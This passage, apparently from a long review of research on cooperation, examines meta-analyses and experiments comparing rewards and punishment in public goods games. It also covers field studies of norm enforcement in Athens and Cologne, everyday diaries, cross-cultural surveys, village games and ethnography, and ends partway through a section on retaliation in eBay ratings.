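A d of 0.2 is a common benchmark for a small effect. All three ranges in the table extend outside −0.2 to 0.2, and so do the narrower 90 percent ranges that equivalence tests normally use. Across all games, the effect of punishment could be larger than that of rewards by as much as 0.41, which is more than half of punishment's whole effect. In repeated games, rewards could be moderately worse than punishment or slightly better.

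The estimate for rewards is imprecise because it is based on only 33 of the 187 results. Balliet and colleagues averaged results that shared a control group, which left 26 results for rewards and 126 for punishment in their detailed comparisons.

Each study assigned players to a treatment or control condition, but nobody assigned the studies themselves to test rewards or punishment, so the two sets of studies also differ in other ways. One-shot games, where both tools are weak, supplied 46 percent of the reward results and 29 percent of the punishment results. If the reward studies had used the same mix of games as the punishment studies, their average would have been about 0.62 instead of 0.51, which would close more than half of the gap.

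Rewards had an average effect of 1.27 in shared-resource games, based on five results, but only 0.34 in public goods games, where punishment had an effect of 0.74. Twelve of the 19 reward results from public goods games came from one-shot games, which explains part of that shortfall. The few from repeated games average about 0.7.

Rewards had the larger effect in American studies (0.88, against 0.62 for punishment), but punishment had the larger effect in Dutch studies (0.77, against 0.16 for rewards). All ten Dutch reward results came from one-shot games. With so few studies, the comparison between rewards and punishment depends heavily on which laboratories studied rewards.

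### Who gives the reward

In 19 of the 26 reward results, the reward came from a central source, usually the experimenter, so a player who cooperates may receive a bonus without any other player paying for it. These studies show that people respond to rewards, but they cannot show whether group members would keep paying for them, which was the main problem in the peer reward experiments.

Central and peer rewards had almost the same average effect (0.50 and 0.52), but only seven results were for peer rewards. The list of studies labels the peer rewards in the 2009 experiment by Rand and colleagues as central. This may be a misprint, since the list has six results for peer rewards and the analysis includes seven.

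The experiment by Sefton and colleagues raises a more serious doubt about comparing these numbers. In it, rewards and punishment raised average contributions equally, yet the meta-analysis gives rewards a d of 0.87 and punishment a d of 0.32. The widths of the confidence intervals suggest that the reward figure was calculated with each group as one observation and the punishment figure with each player as one. Group averages vary less than individual choices, so dividing by their spread gives a larger d for the same rise in contributions. The list also describes the punishment in that experiment as central and free, although players punished one another and paid to do so.

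Balliet and colleagues found that rewards worked better when they cost the giver something than when they were free (effect sizes of 0.97 and 0.32). They suggest that a costly reward shows the giver cares about the group. But all eight results they classified as costly rewards came from repeated games, while the results for free rewards included one-shot games, so repetition could explain much of the gap. Cost still made a difference (p = 0.04) in an analysis that combined rewards with punishment and adjusted for repetition. That analysis found no difference between rewards and punishment, but it explained only 11 percent of the variation between results.

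Balliet and colleagues' meta-analysis provides little evidence on whether the effect of rewards depends on reputation. They found no reward studies with changing groups, and they did not record whether players had persistent identities. For punishment, the effect was 0.92 in repeated games with fixed groups, 0.62 in repeated games with changing groups and 0.32 in one-shot games. Choi and Ahn's experiment, which tested rewards in both fixed and changing groups, appeared two years later.

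### Earnings

Balliet and colleagues pooled only effects on cooperation, so their estimates leave out the strongest result of the 2009 experiment, that players earned more with rewards. Their meta-analysis includes a large effect from that experiment for punishment (1.61) and a slightly smaller one for rewards (1.41).

Earnings would be harder to pool, partly because the maximum differs between games. In many studies with central rewards, players also did not pay for the rewards, so researchers pooling earnings would have to decide who bears the cost of a bonus from the experimenter.

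### Later meta-analyses

Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, drew on the Cooperation Databank, a searchable collection of cooperation experiments. They found an average effect of 0.60 for punishment, from 214 results in 91 studies, and 0.46 for rewards, from 49 results in 20 studies. They did not test the difference. A calculation like the one above gives a difference of 0.14, with a range from −0.15 to 0.44.

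More reward results did not narrow the range, because many came from the same studies and they differed widely. Jin and colleagues also found signs of skewed reward results in one of two checks for missing studies, so selective publication may have affected the reward estimate. Punishment worked significantly better in repeated games than in one-shot games (p = 0.029). The estimated advantage of repetition was larger for rewards, but too uncertain to be significant (p = 0.23).

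The most useful figures may be the prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect in a new experiment would probably fall. The interval runs from −0.64 to 1.84 for punishment and from −0.88 to 1.79 for rewards. Either incentive could therefore greatly raise cooperation in the next experiment or reduce it, so the average effect is a poor guide to what will happen in any particular group.

*The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior* (Shen, Cai and Wu, 2025) pooled 130 results from 40 studies with 10,289 participants. In these studies, third parties could punish, reward or compensate people. Some of the third parties were computer programs, and some interventions were praise, criticism or gossip. The outcomes include sharing, trust and contributions to a public good.

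| Meta-analysis | Punishment | Reward | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balliet and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.51 | Not included |
| Jin and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.46 | Not reported |
| Shen and colleagues, third parties only | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

Shen and colleagues use Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size. When they compared rewards and punishment directly, rewards had a significantly smaller effect. But an overall test across all the types of intervention was not significant (p = 0.106), and they concluded that the type makes no significant difference. This conclusion has the same weakness as calling rewards and punishment "equivalent", since the overall test also includes compensation, for which they had only five results.

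A few of the pooled studies tested both rewards and punishment under the same conditions, and their results conflict. In a Chinese thesis from 2009, rewards from a computer had larger effects than punishment in all three comparisons. In an experiment by Fiedler and Haruvy, published in 2017, punishment by outsiders was more effective than rewards in both comparisons with a control group that had no third party.

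All three averages favour punishment by a modest margin, but they are not independent because their pools of studies overlap. The third-party results come from people who had no stake in the public good and so gained nothing directly from cooperation. These results leave out the exchange of favours that made rewards profitable in fixed groups.

### One experiment with 360 versions

A meta-analysis cannot easily separate the effect of one design choice from other differences between laboratories. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, avoided this problem by running hundreds of versions of the game with the same software and recruitment methods. The 7,100 participants played online in groups of 2 to 20, for 1 to 30 rounds, and made 147,618 decisions.

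The researchers varied 14 features, including group size, game length, the return on contributions, whether players could chat or see one another's earnings, whether they knew when the game would end, and whether rewards were available. Depending on the game, players either started with money in their own accounts and chose how much to put into the pool, or started with the money in the pool and chose how much to take out. Some games allowed only all-or-nothing contributions.

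The researchers set up each version as a pair of games that differed only in whether players could punish. They first ran about 160 pairs, mostly once each, to cover as many combinations as possible. They then ran 20 new pairs, with 8 to 12 groups per condition, to check whether the patterns held beyond the first set.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, first set | 73% | 80% |
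| Average contribution, second set | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings score, first set | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Earnings score, second set | 0.72 | 0.68 |

An earnings score of 1 corresponds to full contributions without rewards. Punishment raised contributions in both sets but lowered average earnings. The loss was significant in the first set (p = 0.005) and borderline in the second (p = 0.056). Contributions were already high without punishment, which left less room for improvement than in the laboratory games where cooperation collapsed.

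The effect of punishment on earnings varied widely. For the first set, Alsobay and colleagues grouped games with similar features into 20 clusters. Punishment raised the score from 0.56 to 0.80 (43 percent) in one cluster and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.44 (44 percent) in another. These percentages refer to the score, not the money players took home. In the basic 20-unit game, the same changes in score would raise earnings from about 26.7 to 29.6 units (11 percent) and lower them from about 29.4 to 25.3 units (14 percent).

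The second set is better evidence, and its effects ranged from a loss of 44 percent to a gain of 29 percent. But the largest gains and losses among 20 imprecise estimates tend to exaggerate the true range. The cluster with the 44 percent loss contained only 13 groups, and chance alone could have produced a loss that large. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between versions of the game account for about a third of the variation in the measured effects, and chance for the rest.

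### Predicting when punishment pays

To find out which features mattered, Alsobay and colleagues fitted statistical models to the first set of games. They then used the models to predict what groups in the second set would earn with punishment, based on the game's features and what groups earned without punishment. Their best model explained 53 percent of the variation. They also gave the same task to 53 academics and 500 members of the public. The academics' average forecast and the public's were both barely better than guessing the same number every time, and no individual beat the model. The academics did no better than the public.

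The researchers then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error when scrambled | Effect on earnings in games with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | Higher with chat |
| Whether money starts in the pool | 18% | Depends on whether players can contribute part of it |
| Length of the game | 11.5% | Longer games help only with chat |
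| Rewards available | 4.6% | Higher with rewards |
| Leverage of punishment | Close to zero | No clear effect |

Chat mattered about three times as much as any other feature. Players who can talk can agree on how much to contribute and whom to punish, which may prevent needless or vengeful punishment. The experiment did not test these explanations. The result fits the Valencia experiment by Andrighetto and colleagues, where messages about what people ought to contribute raised contributions by half.

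The finding about game length is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Gächter, Renner and Sefton found that punishment raised net earnings over 50 rounds even though players could not talk. The online games lasted at most 30 rounds and began with more cooperative players, so the threat of punishment may have increased cooperation less.

The leverage of punishment affected the accuracy of predictions less than any other feature. Balliet and colleagues had also found no pattern, with effects of 0.87, 0.76, 0.84 and 0.90 at leverages of 1, 2, 3 and 4. But experiments that varied only leverage, such as *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, found that it mattered a great deal.

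Several things could explain the conflict. Three quarters of the studies that Balliet and colleagues compared used a leverage of 3, so they had few other values to compare it with. The online experiment measured earnings, which higher leverage had not reliably raised in the laboratory either. Alsobay and colleagues add that their model may have picked up chance patterns. Shen and colleagues measured the size of a penalty or reward relative to the gain from misbehaving, which is closer to what a free rider would care about, and found that relatively larger ones worked better (p = 0.042). Leverage is still the best explanation for the differences between the early punishment experiments.

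All the players recruited for the second set lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, so the experiment does not cover the differences between societies that Herrmann and colleagues found. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns of a "large gap" between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. He recommends that policymakers run a similar experiment in the setting they care about.

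### What the experiment says about rewards

The two games in each pair either both had rewards or both lacked them, so the pairs show what punishment adds to a game with rewards and to a game without them. They do not compare rewards alone with punishment alone. The researchers assigned rewards to some versions of the game and not others, so their public data could support that comparison, but they did not report it.

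Groups that could punish earned more when they could also reward. This agrees with the laboratory finding by Sefton and colleagues that players punished about a quarter as much when they could also reward, which would reduce the losses from punishment. In the online games, each tool was available in about half of the versions, and players gave 29,804 rewards and 15,471 punishments. The benefit of rewards was consistent but small compared with that of chat.

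Rewards were also much less valuable than in the 2009 experiment, with a leverage of 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 3. If four players each gave one another rewards costing 4 units, as in the 2009 game, each would spend 12 units and receive between 6 and 18, ending up between 6 units worse off and 6 units better off. In 2009, the same exchange left each player 24 units better off.

One group showed how much the return on rewards matters. Its 15 players coordinated over chat and spent all their coins on rewarding one another in every round. Players paid for rewards out of everything they had earned so far, so the gains compounded. At a return of 1.5, a sum passed on ten times grows to about 58 times its original size. The group earned 27 times as much as full contributors who gave no rewards. Alsobay and colleagues excluded it as an outlier, which is reasonable in a study of punishment.

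### Revealing who punished

One of the 14 features was whether players could learn who had punished or rewarded them and others. If fear of retaliation were a major reason why punishment fails, hiding who had punished should have made punishment noticeably more profitable. Alsobay and colleagues report no such effect. They discuss only features that improved the predictions or had an effect in a consistent direction, and this was not one of them.

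The lack of an effect from revealing names is weak evidence against retaliation. Revealing names also lets players repay rewards and thank people who punish free riders, and these benefits could have offset the harm from retaliation. Players could also easily miss the names, which appeared only when they moved the pointer over someone's picture at the end of a round. Names cannot have mattered in single-round games. With mostly one group per condition, an effect that depended on several other features would be hard to detect.

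Being able to see other players' earnings reduced the benefit of longer games with chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but cannot tell which applies. Players may lose interest in punishing when they see free riders or non-punishers earning more, or they may hold back for fear of retaliation.

The experiment could not test the other half of the reputation argument, that rewards work only when players can recognise one another. Groups stayed together throughout the game in every version, and players could always see each member's contribution. A test would need versions in which groups or player labels change, and rewards that return clearly more than they cost.

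## Field experiments, diaries and small societies

In all the games so far, the rules told players how much a punishment or reward cost and what effect it would have. On a station platform or in a village, people who object to someone's behaviour can speak up, stay silent, refuse a favour or complain to others, but they can only guess the consequences of each choice.

| Method | What it can show about laboratory results | What it leaves open |
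|---|---|---|
| Staged violations in public | Whether people who don't know they are in an experiment punish a stranger | Whether the punishment changes behaviour or leaves anyone better off |
| Diaries | How people respond to friends, relatives and colleagues as well as strangers | What causes the response, since nobody assigns the wrongs at random |
| Surveys | Which responses people approve of | What they would actually do |
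| Ethnography | How communities enforce rules over many years | What would happen without the enforcement |
| Games played in villages | Whether results from students hold elsewhere | Whether people use the same tools when no experimenter offers them |
| Randomised changes to real projects | Whether a reward or a visible record raises real contributions | Whether peers would provide the reward themselves |

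### Breaking rules in the Athens subway

For *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) had their team break two rules 150 times each at Syntagma, the main subway station in Athens. In one test, a team member stood on the left of an escalator and blocked people who wanted to walk up. In the other, a team member dropped a ball of coloured paper or a plastic bottle in front of a passenger. A colleague nearby recorded whether the passenger objected. On the escalator, the violator ignored the first request to move, so the researchers counted an objection as punishment only if the passenger insisted.

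Passengers punished 29 of the escalator violations (19.3 percent) and 6 of the littering violations (4 percent). By contrast, 88.6 percent of the Athens players in the 16-city experiment by Herrmann and colleagues paid to punish somebody. That comparison overstates the gap, because a laboratory player could punish three people in every round, while a passenger had one chance. Athenians are not unusually reluctant to punish, since their laboratory rate was close to Nottingham's (89.5 percent) and Zurich's (82.6 percent).

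In a survey of 150 passengers at the same station, 91 percent of those asked about littering said it would bother them a lot or quite a lot, compared with 45 percent of those asked about blocking the escalator. Indifference therefore does not explain why people stayed silent about litter. Among people who objected to a violation but would not confront the violator, 61 percent gave fear of retaliation as a reason (72 percent for littering and 45 percent for the escalator). Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that passengers expect retaliation from someone who litters because that person must know the rule and not care, whereas someone blocking an escalator may not know the rule.

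Revenge can also do far more harm in a subway than in a laboratory, where a player can lose at most the day's earnings. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis cite a pensioner in Munich whom two teenagers beat severely after he asked them to stop smoking in a station.

Some of the Athens results fit this explanation less well. Passengers confronted a 1.90-metre man in 10 of 100 cases, a 1.70-metre man in 12 and a 1.70-metre woman in 13, so the violator's size and sex made no detectable difference. Nearly 19 percent of those surveyed said they would confront a litterer, more than four times the share who did. Because people predicted their own behaviour poorly, the reasons they gave may also be unreliable.

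### Refusing to help

The Athens passengers could confront the violator or let the matter go. The same researchers, working with Bettina Rockenbach, then gave passengers a safer way to show disapproval. They hired drama students to act out scenes at the two busiest stations in Cologne, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*. An actor threw a paper coffee cup on the platform near a passenger. In some scenes the actor then dropped books, and the passenger could choose whether to help. A follow-up experiment, published in 2016, used the same scenes with either the cup or a large paper bag of rubbish.

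| Experiment | What the passenger saw | Confronted the actor | Helped with the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Books only | – | 39.7% |
| 2014 | Cup only | 17.0% | – |
| 2014 | Cup, then books | 6.8% | 18.6% |
| 2016 | Cup only | 18.6% | – |
| 2016 | Bag only | 21.0% | – |
| 2016 | Cup, then books | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| 2016 | Bag, then books | 7.8% | 11.8% |

The 2014 figures come from the University of Cologne's summary, *How do we punish norm violators?* (2014). In that experiment, littering cut the rate of helping by 21 percentage points, so roughly one passenger in five seems to have withheld help because of the littered cup. That is more than the 17 percent who confronted the actor when they had no other way to respond.

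The Cologne results support Rand and colleagues' suggestion that people mostly punish one another by withholding benefits, at least among strangers. Refusing to pick up someone's books saves effort and gives the other person little to retaliate against.

Confrontation fell by more than half when passengers could refuse to help. Because it comes from what people did, this is better evidence of a wish to avoid conflict than survey answers. It doesn't prove they were afraid, though, since some may have felt that refusing help was penalty enough.

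In Cologne, passengers confronted female litterers nearly five times as often as male litterers, and withheld help more often from the men. The researchers think passengers saw less risk of a confrontation escalating with a woman. The Athens experiment found no such difference, but it recorded only six confrontations over litter, too few to show one.

The researchers also tested whether bystanders reward people who confront litterers. In these scenes, one actor told off another for littering and then dropped a bag of books in front of a passenger. Passengers helped this actor no more often than they helped an actor who had done nothing. Players in Kiyonari and Barclay's laboratory study were similarly unwilling to reward people who punished free riders, so a person who speaks up on a platform apparently can't count on others to reward them for it.

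### Larger offences, same response

In laboratory games, people punish large offences more than small ones. Fehr and Gächter's players spent more than twice as much on punishing those who contributed far less than the others as on punishing those who contributed slightly less. Evolutionary models of cooperation through punishment also need the penalty to grow with the offence.

Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, tested whether people punish worse violations more by comparing reactions to a littered cup and a littered bag. Passengers in their surveys considered the bag worse and thought that dropping it deserved a stronger reprimand. But the 404 passengers in the experiment confronted the two kinds of litterer about equally often (14.9 percent for the cup and 14.4 percent for the bag) and in equally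 strong words, and they helped them about equally rarely. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an increase as large as the one seen in the laboratory, but it could have missed a small one.

Among survey respondents who said that the litter would bother them but that they would not confront the litterer, 54 percent feared retaliation over the cup and 67 percent over the bag, the more serious offence (p = 0.049). Fear can't explain why passengers withheld help equally from both litterers, because no respondent said they would help a litterer to avoid revenge. Dropping a single cup seems to have been enough for the passengers who withheld help. Of the respondents who would refuse to help at least one of the two litterers, 90 percent would refuse both.

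If contributors to a public good punished large and small offences equally, a free rider who held back 20 units would be punished no more than one who held back 5. Balafoutas and colleagues conclude that societies may need formal institutions to deter large offences between strangers.

A separate team repeated the Athens littering test in Bern, Zurich and New York. People enforced the rule in all three cities, more often in the Swiss ones, and tended to show disapproval subtly rather than challenge the litterer directly. According to the British Psychological Society, they seldom intervened in places that were already dirty. Informal enforcement may therefore be weakest where litter is worst.

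### Two weeks of everyday wrongs

The strangers in these platform experiments have no shared past or future, so the results cannot show how people treat a colleague or a brother. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, sent 257 people in the Netherlands a survey every evening for two weeks. It asked whether anyone had done something they considered wrong, to them or to somebody else, and how they had responded. Participants reported about 1,500 wrongs, and later surveys asked what they had done about them since.

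| Response | Same day | Same day, if present at the event | One to two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told someone else about it | 44.1% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| Confronted the offender | 35.4% | 42.6% | 24.9% |
| Avoided the offender | 34.8% | 37.4% | 27.9% |

Confrontation was much more common in the diary study than in Athens or Cologne. The diary included offenders whom participants knew, and participants reported the most important wrong of the day, while the station experiments recorded how everyone responded to litter. Being asked every evening may also have made participants more willing to intervene. When one stranger wronged another, as on the platforms, participants confronted the offender much less often.

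People confronted offenders more readily when they were the victim, had more power than the offender, or cared more about the offender's welfare. They gossiped more when they had less power or cared less about the offender. The more morally wrong they thought an act was, the more they gossiped about or avoided the offender, and the less they confronted them. Molho and colleagues interpret this as people weighing the benefit of changing someone's behaviour against the risk of retaliation.

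Onlookers felt as strong an urge to punish as victims did, but acted on it less. This may help reconcile the field and laboratory evidence. In most games, a player who is angry at a free rider can punish them immediately, for a small, known price and often anonymously. The games may therefore measure the urge to punish fairly well but overstate how often people act on it.

The diary gives weaker evidence about what punishment achieves. Participants reported their own behaviour, and nobody measured whether gossip or avoidance harmed the offender. The survey asked about wrongs, so it also gives no evidence of how often people reward one another for doing right.

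### Which responses people consider proper

People who confront someone risk disapproval from onlookers as well as retaliation. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people to rate the behaviour in ten situations and four possible responses to each. In one situation, somebody used up a shared resource. In others, people did something out of place, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral, or reacted too harshly to another person.

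| Response | Average rating, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.67 |
| Make an angry remark | 2.61 |
| Talk to others about it | 2.40 |
| Avoid the person in future | 2.02 |

People rated doing nothing highest in 31 countries and an angry remark highest in the other 26. The average rating for physical confrontation was only 1.80, but for a different set of situations. In nearly every country, the worse people thought a behaviour was, the more acceptable they found remarks, gossip and avoidance, and the less acceptable they found doing nothing.

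These ratings cast doubt on models in which people lose their good reputation if they fail to punish. People in much of the world seem to consider it respectable to do nothing about minor offences. The survey provides much less evidence about serious free riding, because only one of its ten situations involved overusing a shared resource.

Countries differed more in which response they preferred than in how much they approved of punishment overall. In richer countries, people disapproved more of physical confrontation (r = −0.67) and approved more of gossip (r = 0.58). *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures*, which uses five of the same situations, reports that these emotions influence such judgments most where people value individual autonomy highly. Many laboratory experiments offer only one form of punishment, the loss of money, so they cannot detect differences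 in which response people prefer.

In countries where people approved more of a response, they also reported using it more (r = 0.60 for gossip and between 0.40 and 0.49 for confrontation and avoidance). However, both measures come from the same questionnaire, and many participants were students. The Athens survey also shows that people can say they would confront someone far more often than they do.

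### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that economists had concluded too much from punishment experiments. He accepted the narrow reading of these experiments, that they measure people's willingness to pay to hurt a free rider, but rejected the wide reading, that they reproduce the mechanism that sustains cooperation in real communities. In his review of the anthropological literature, he found no evidence that small societies without central authority use costly material punishment to enforce their rules, except in sexual conflicts. People there rely on methods that burden the punisher less, such as ridicule, gossip and avoidance. Where communities do punish, he argued, institutions usually coordinate the punishment and reduce the burden of carrying it out.

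Balafoutas and Nikiforakis agree that costly punishment seems rare but draw a weaker conclusion. Members of small societies meet repeatedly and have many ways to enforce a rule, so the absence of costly punishment there does not show whether people would use it in a single meeting with no alternative. The economist Marco Casari argues that people may seldom use costly punishment because they can withhold rewards instead. The Cologne experiment supports this explanation.

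Punishment can also work when it is rarely seen, if the threat is enough to keep people in line. For this reason, players in the 50-round experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton seldom needed to punish. Researchers cannot tell a successful threat from no threat by observation alone, but they can by staging a violation and seeing what happens to the person who breaks the rule. In Athens and Cologne, usually nothing happened. That counts against the threat of punishment as an explanation for order among strangers, but not in villages where everyone knows the offender.

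In 2005 Polly Wiessner published an analysis of 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, a Kalahari people who lived by hunting and gathering. She found that people enforced norms often, and by criticism far more than by praise. They tended to begin with jokes, mockery or mild complaints, and others often joined in, which shared the burden. Peer punishment was common and mattered to the community, but it looked little like the punishment in experiments, where a player pays alone to take three units from somebody. The study is also some evidence against the idea that small societies rely mainly on rewards, though sharing food with a generous neighbour would not show up as praise.

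The strongest counterexample to Guala comes from warfare. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 on 88 cattle raids by the Turkana, herders in East Africa who have no central government. Several hundred warriors, many of them strangers to one another, may join a raid. All of them benefit if it succeeds, so each has a reason to hang back. Some warriors desert or act as cowards, and their communities punish them with beatings and fines. This costly material punishment supports a public good on a large scale.

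The Turkana case does not fully support the laboratory games, because the community imposes these punishments together. A deserter who wants revenge has to take on a whole group, not one accuser. Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles had modelled this idea a year earlier and found that punishment can spread when people wait until enough others will join them. The disagreement with Guala is partly about words. The Turkana use costly peer punishment if the term covers any material penalty that ordinary members impose, but there is still little evidence outside experiments of individuals punishing alone at their own expense.

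### Games in Bougainville and Rwanda

Researchers have also run these games with the Teop, a small society on Bougainville in Papua New Guinea. Each player in an anonymous pair received 10 kina, the local currency, to keep or give away. If a player gave the money away, the other player received 20 kina. In some versions, each player could then spend up to 4 kina on punishment, and each kina spent took 5 from the other player. In others, a "Big Man", a respected figure with informal authority in the village, watched the player decide.

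| Version | Share who gave |
|---|---|
| No observer, no punishment | 47% |
| Punishment | About 60% |
| Own village's Big Man watching | 64% |
| Big Man watching, with punishment | About 60% |
| Big Man from another group watching | 41% |

The differences among the three highest rates could easily be due to chance, since the main versions had 57 to 70 players each and the last had only 27. Earnings differed much more clearly. Players earned more than in the basic game only when their own Big Man watched and nobody could punish, and they earned less than in the basic game in both versions with punishment. The Teop also punished people who had given, at a much higher rate than in most Western samples.

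People in a small society punished when given the means, which supports Guala's narrow reading. The players spent 57 percent of their punishment money when unobserved and 45 percent when the Big Man was present. This suggests that they did not expect punishing to improve their standing with him, or that they thought losing face was enough of a penalty for a free rider.

Schenker (2018), in *Reciprocity or Equity?*, analysed public goods games that Alexander Coutts ran in 150 Rwandan villages in 2013. Unlike the Teop, some of these villagers could reward one another. In each game, twelve villagers received 400 Rwandan francs each and decided how much to put into a pool that the experimenters tripled and shared, so the marginal per capita return was 0.25. After one ordinary round, some villages repeated it, while in others each player could penalise or reward one randomly chosen member of the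 group. Players saw this person's contribution without learning their identity.

Both rewards and punishment raised contributions, by similar amounts. The effect of rewards is surprising because Walker and Halloran's American students did not respond to them in a single round, and an unknown recipient cannot repay a favour. Perhaps villagers who will go on living together expect their generosity to be repaid in some other way, even when the game hides names. Differences in the stakes or the instructions could also explain the result. The failure of one-shot rewards in student laboratories may therefore not be a general rule.

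Schenker also cites a study of real contributions, in which Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty found that Kenyan parents gave less to their local schools where the community could do little to sanction those who didn't pay. This fits the idea that a threat can matter even if people rarely carry it out, but communities with weak sanctions may differ in other ways that affect giving.

### Names on a sign-up sheet

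The Big Man's presence raised cooperation without punishment. In *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (2013), Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues looked for a similar effect among neighbours in the United States. They worked with an electricity company that was recruiting households for a programme to prevent blackouts. Members let the company turn down their air conditioning when demand was high, which caused them slight discomfort but benefited everybody on the grid.

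The study covered 2,413 people. Residents could join on sheets posted in shared areas of their housing. Some sheets asked for a name and apartment number, so neighbours could see who had joined, while others asked only for a code. Sign-ups were three times as high when neighbours could identify the volunteers. This increase was more than four times that produced by the $25 payment the company had previously offered.

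The pattern of responses suggests that people were thinking of their reputations. Names mattered more in apartment buildings than in separate houses, and more to owners than to tenants, who are likely to move sooner. In laboratory terms, these neighbours had persistent identities and expected to meet again. But the researchers measured sign-ups and not how neighbours reacted, so the experiment cannot show whether people hoped for approval or feared disapproval, and it is not evidence that rewards work better than punishment.

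Tripling is also far from typical. The meta-analysis *Does observability affect prosociality?* finds that being observed has a small positive effect on generous behaviour on average, and that the effect varies with the circumstances. Many studies of observability use strangers or only hint that someone is watching.

van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested whether a good record brings actual rewards. They used an online community whose members provide travellers with a free service that costs the provider something. The researchers invented travellers whose profiles differed only in whether they included references from people they had helped, and sent 189 requests to members around the world.

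| | Record of helping others | No such record |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 96 | 93 |
| Received any reply | 53.1% | 40.9% |
| Received an immediate yes | 28.1% | 12.9% |

As in the laboratory helping games, strangers favoured people who had helped others, and were about twice as likely to help them. The travellers were invented and had never done the members a favour, so this was indirect reciprocity. Members may also have felt safer with someone whom others had found trustworthy as a provider, although every profile described its owner as a good person. The numbers are small, and in one group, Israeli women, those with a record of helping had their requests accepted slightly less often than those without one.

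### Awards from peers and pay from organisations

Volunteers write Wikipedia, a public good on which most readers free ride. Editors can thank one another by posting a "barnstar", a small image, on the recipient's public page. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, chose 200 editors from the most active 1 percent, none of whom had ever received a barnstar. They gave one to a random half and followed all 200 editors' edits for 90 days.

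The researchers report that the award raised median productivity by 60 percent. They divided each editor's running total of edits by the number made in the 30 days before the award. This ratio ended at 2.94 for recipients and 2.21 for the rest. The 60 percent figure is correct if the totals include those first 30 days, because the ratios for the period after the award are then 1.94 and 1.21. If they don't, the gain is about a third. The gain is substantial either way and lasted the whole 90 days. Of the 19 editors who stopped editing altogether, only five had received the award.

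Giving a barnstar takes a minute or so, which nearly removes the problem of getting people to give rewards. But the experimenters chose the recipients at random, so the study measures the effect of an award, not whether editors give awards to those who deserve them. Some evidence suggests they may not. Twelve recipients later received barnstars from other editors, compared with two in the control group, and those twelve had been no more productive than the other recipients. Editors seem to have rewarded people who already looked distinguished.

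Pay from an organisation differs from a reward from a peer because the employer or utility company bears the cost and follows a fixed rule. No member of the group has to pay or decide whether a colleague deserves something. The payment also does not show a colleague's regard, and the recipient has no friend to repay.

Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, pooled 1,568 estimates from 44 economics experiments on how money affects performance in work, school, games and activities such as giving blood. After correcting for the tendency to publish positive results, they found an effect at or near zero in field experiments and a weak effect in the laboratory (a partial correlation of 0.07, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship). Most of this evidence concerns individual effort, so it is a reason for caution about cash bonuses but has little bearing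 on whether neighbours or colleagues can sustain a public good by rewarding one another.

An organisation could instead pay people to punish so that they don't lose money by doing it, but *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports that such payments undermined cooperation in its experiments. One player decided whether to share money with a receiver, and a third could punish the first and sometimes earned a bonus for doing so. Of the 286 people whom the researchers asked about the game, 63 percent predicted that receivers would do better with a paid punisher. Players who could choose their conditions also chose paid punishers, and earned less as a result.

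## Retaliation in online marketplace ratings

Online marketplaces record millions of reactions, while researchers on station platforms and in villages could watch a few hundred at a time. After a sale on the shopping site eBay, or a stay booked through the home rental site Airbnb, buyers and sellers can rate each other. Strangers read these public ratings before they trade, so a good rating rewards the recipient by helping them win later customers, and a bad one works as a punishment. On many sites the person rated could also see the rating and respond in kind, as punished players could in the laboratory experiments on retaliation.

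### How eBay traders rated each other

Until 2007, eBay buyers and sellers could each rate a sale positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published every rating immediately. Buyers took most of the risk because they paid before the seller shipped. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) studied about 700,000 sales from seven countries.

About 70 percent of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, they would have rated each other in 49 percent of sales, but they did so in 64 percent. Sellers rated 87 percent of buyers who had already rated them and 51 percent of those who had not.

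The ratings also matched more closely when the seller rated second, with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.35 when the buyer did. Shared annoyance over a bad sale wouldn't explain this difference, because it would make the ratings match regardless of who rated first. When both ratings were bad, the seller had rated second more than 85 percent of the time. Sellers typically gave a negative rating within a day of receiving one, but took about three days to give one after receiving a positive rating.

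Many buyers seem to have expected retaliation. When only the buyer left a bad rating, the buyer had usually waited for the seller to rate first. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) cites evidence that negative ratings became much more likely towards the end of the rating period, when sellers had less time to respond. *Last Minute Feedback* suggests that other buyers may have left no rating.

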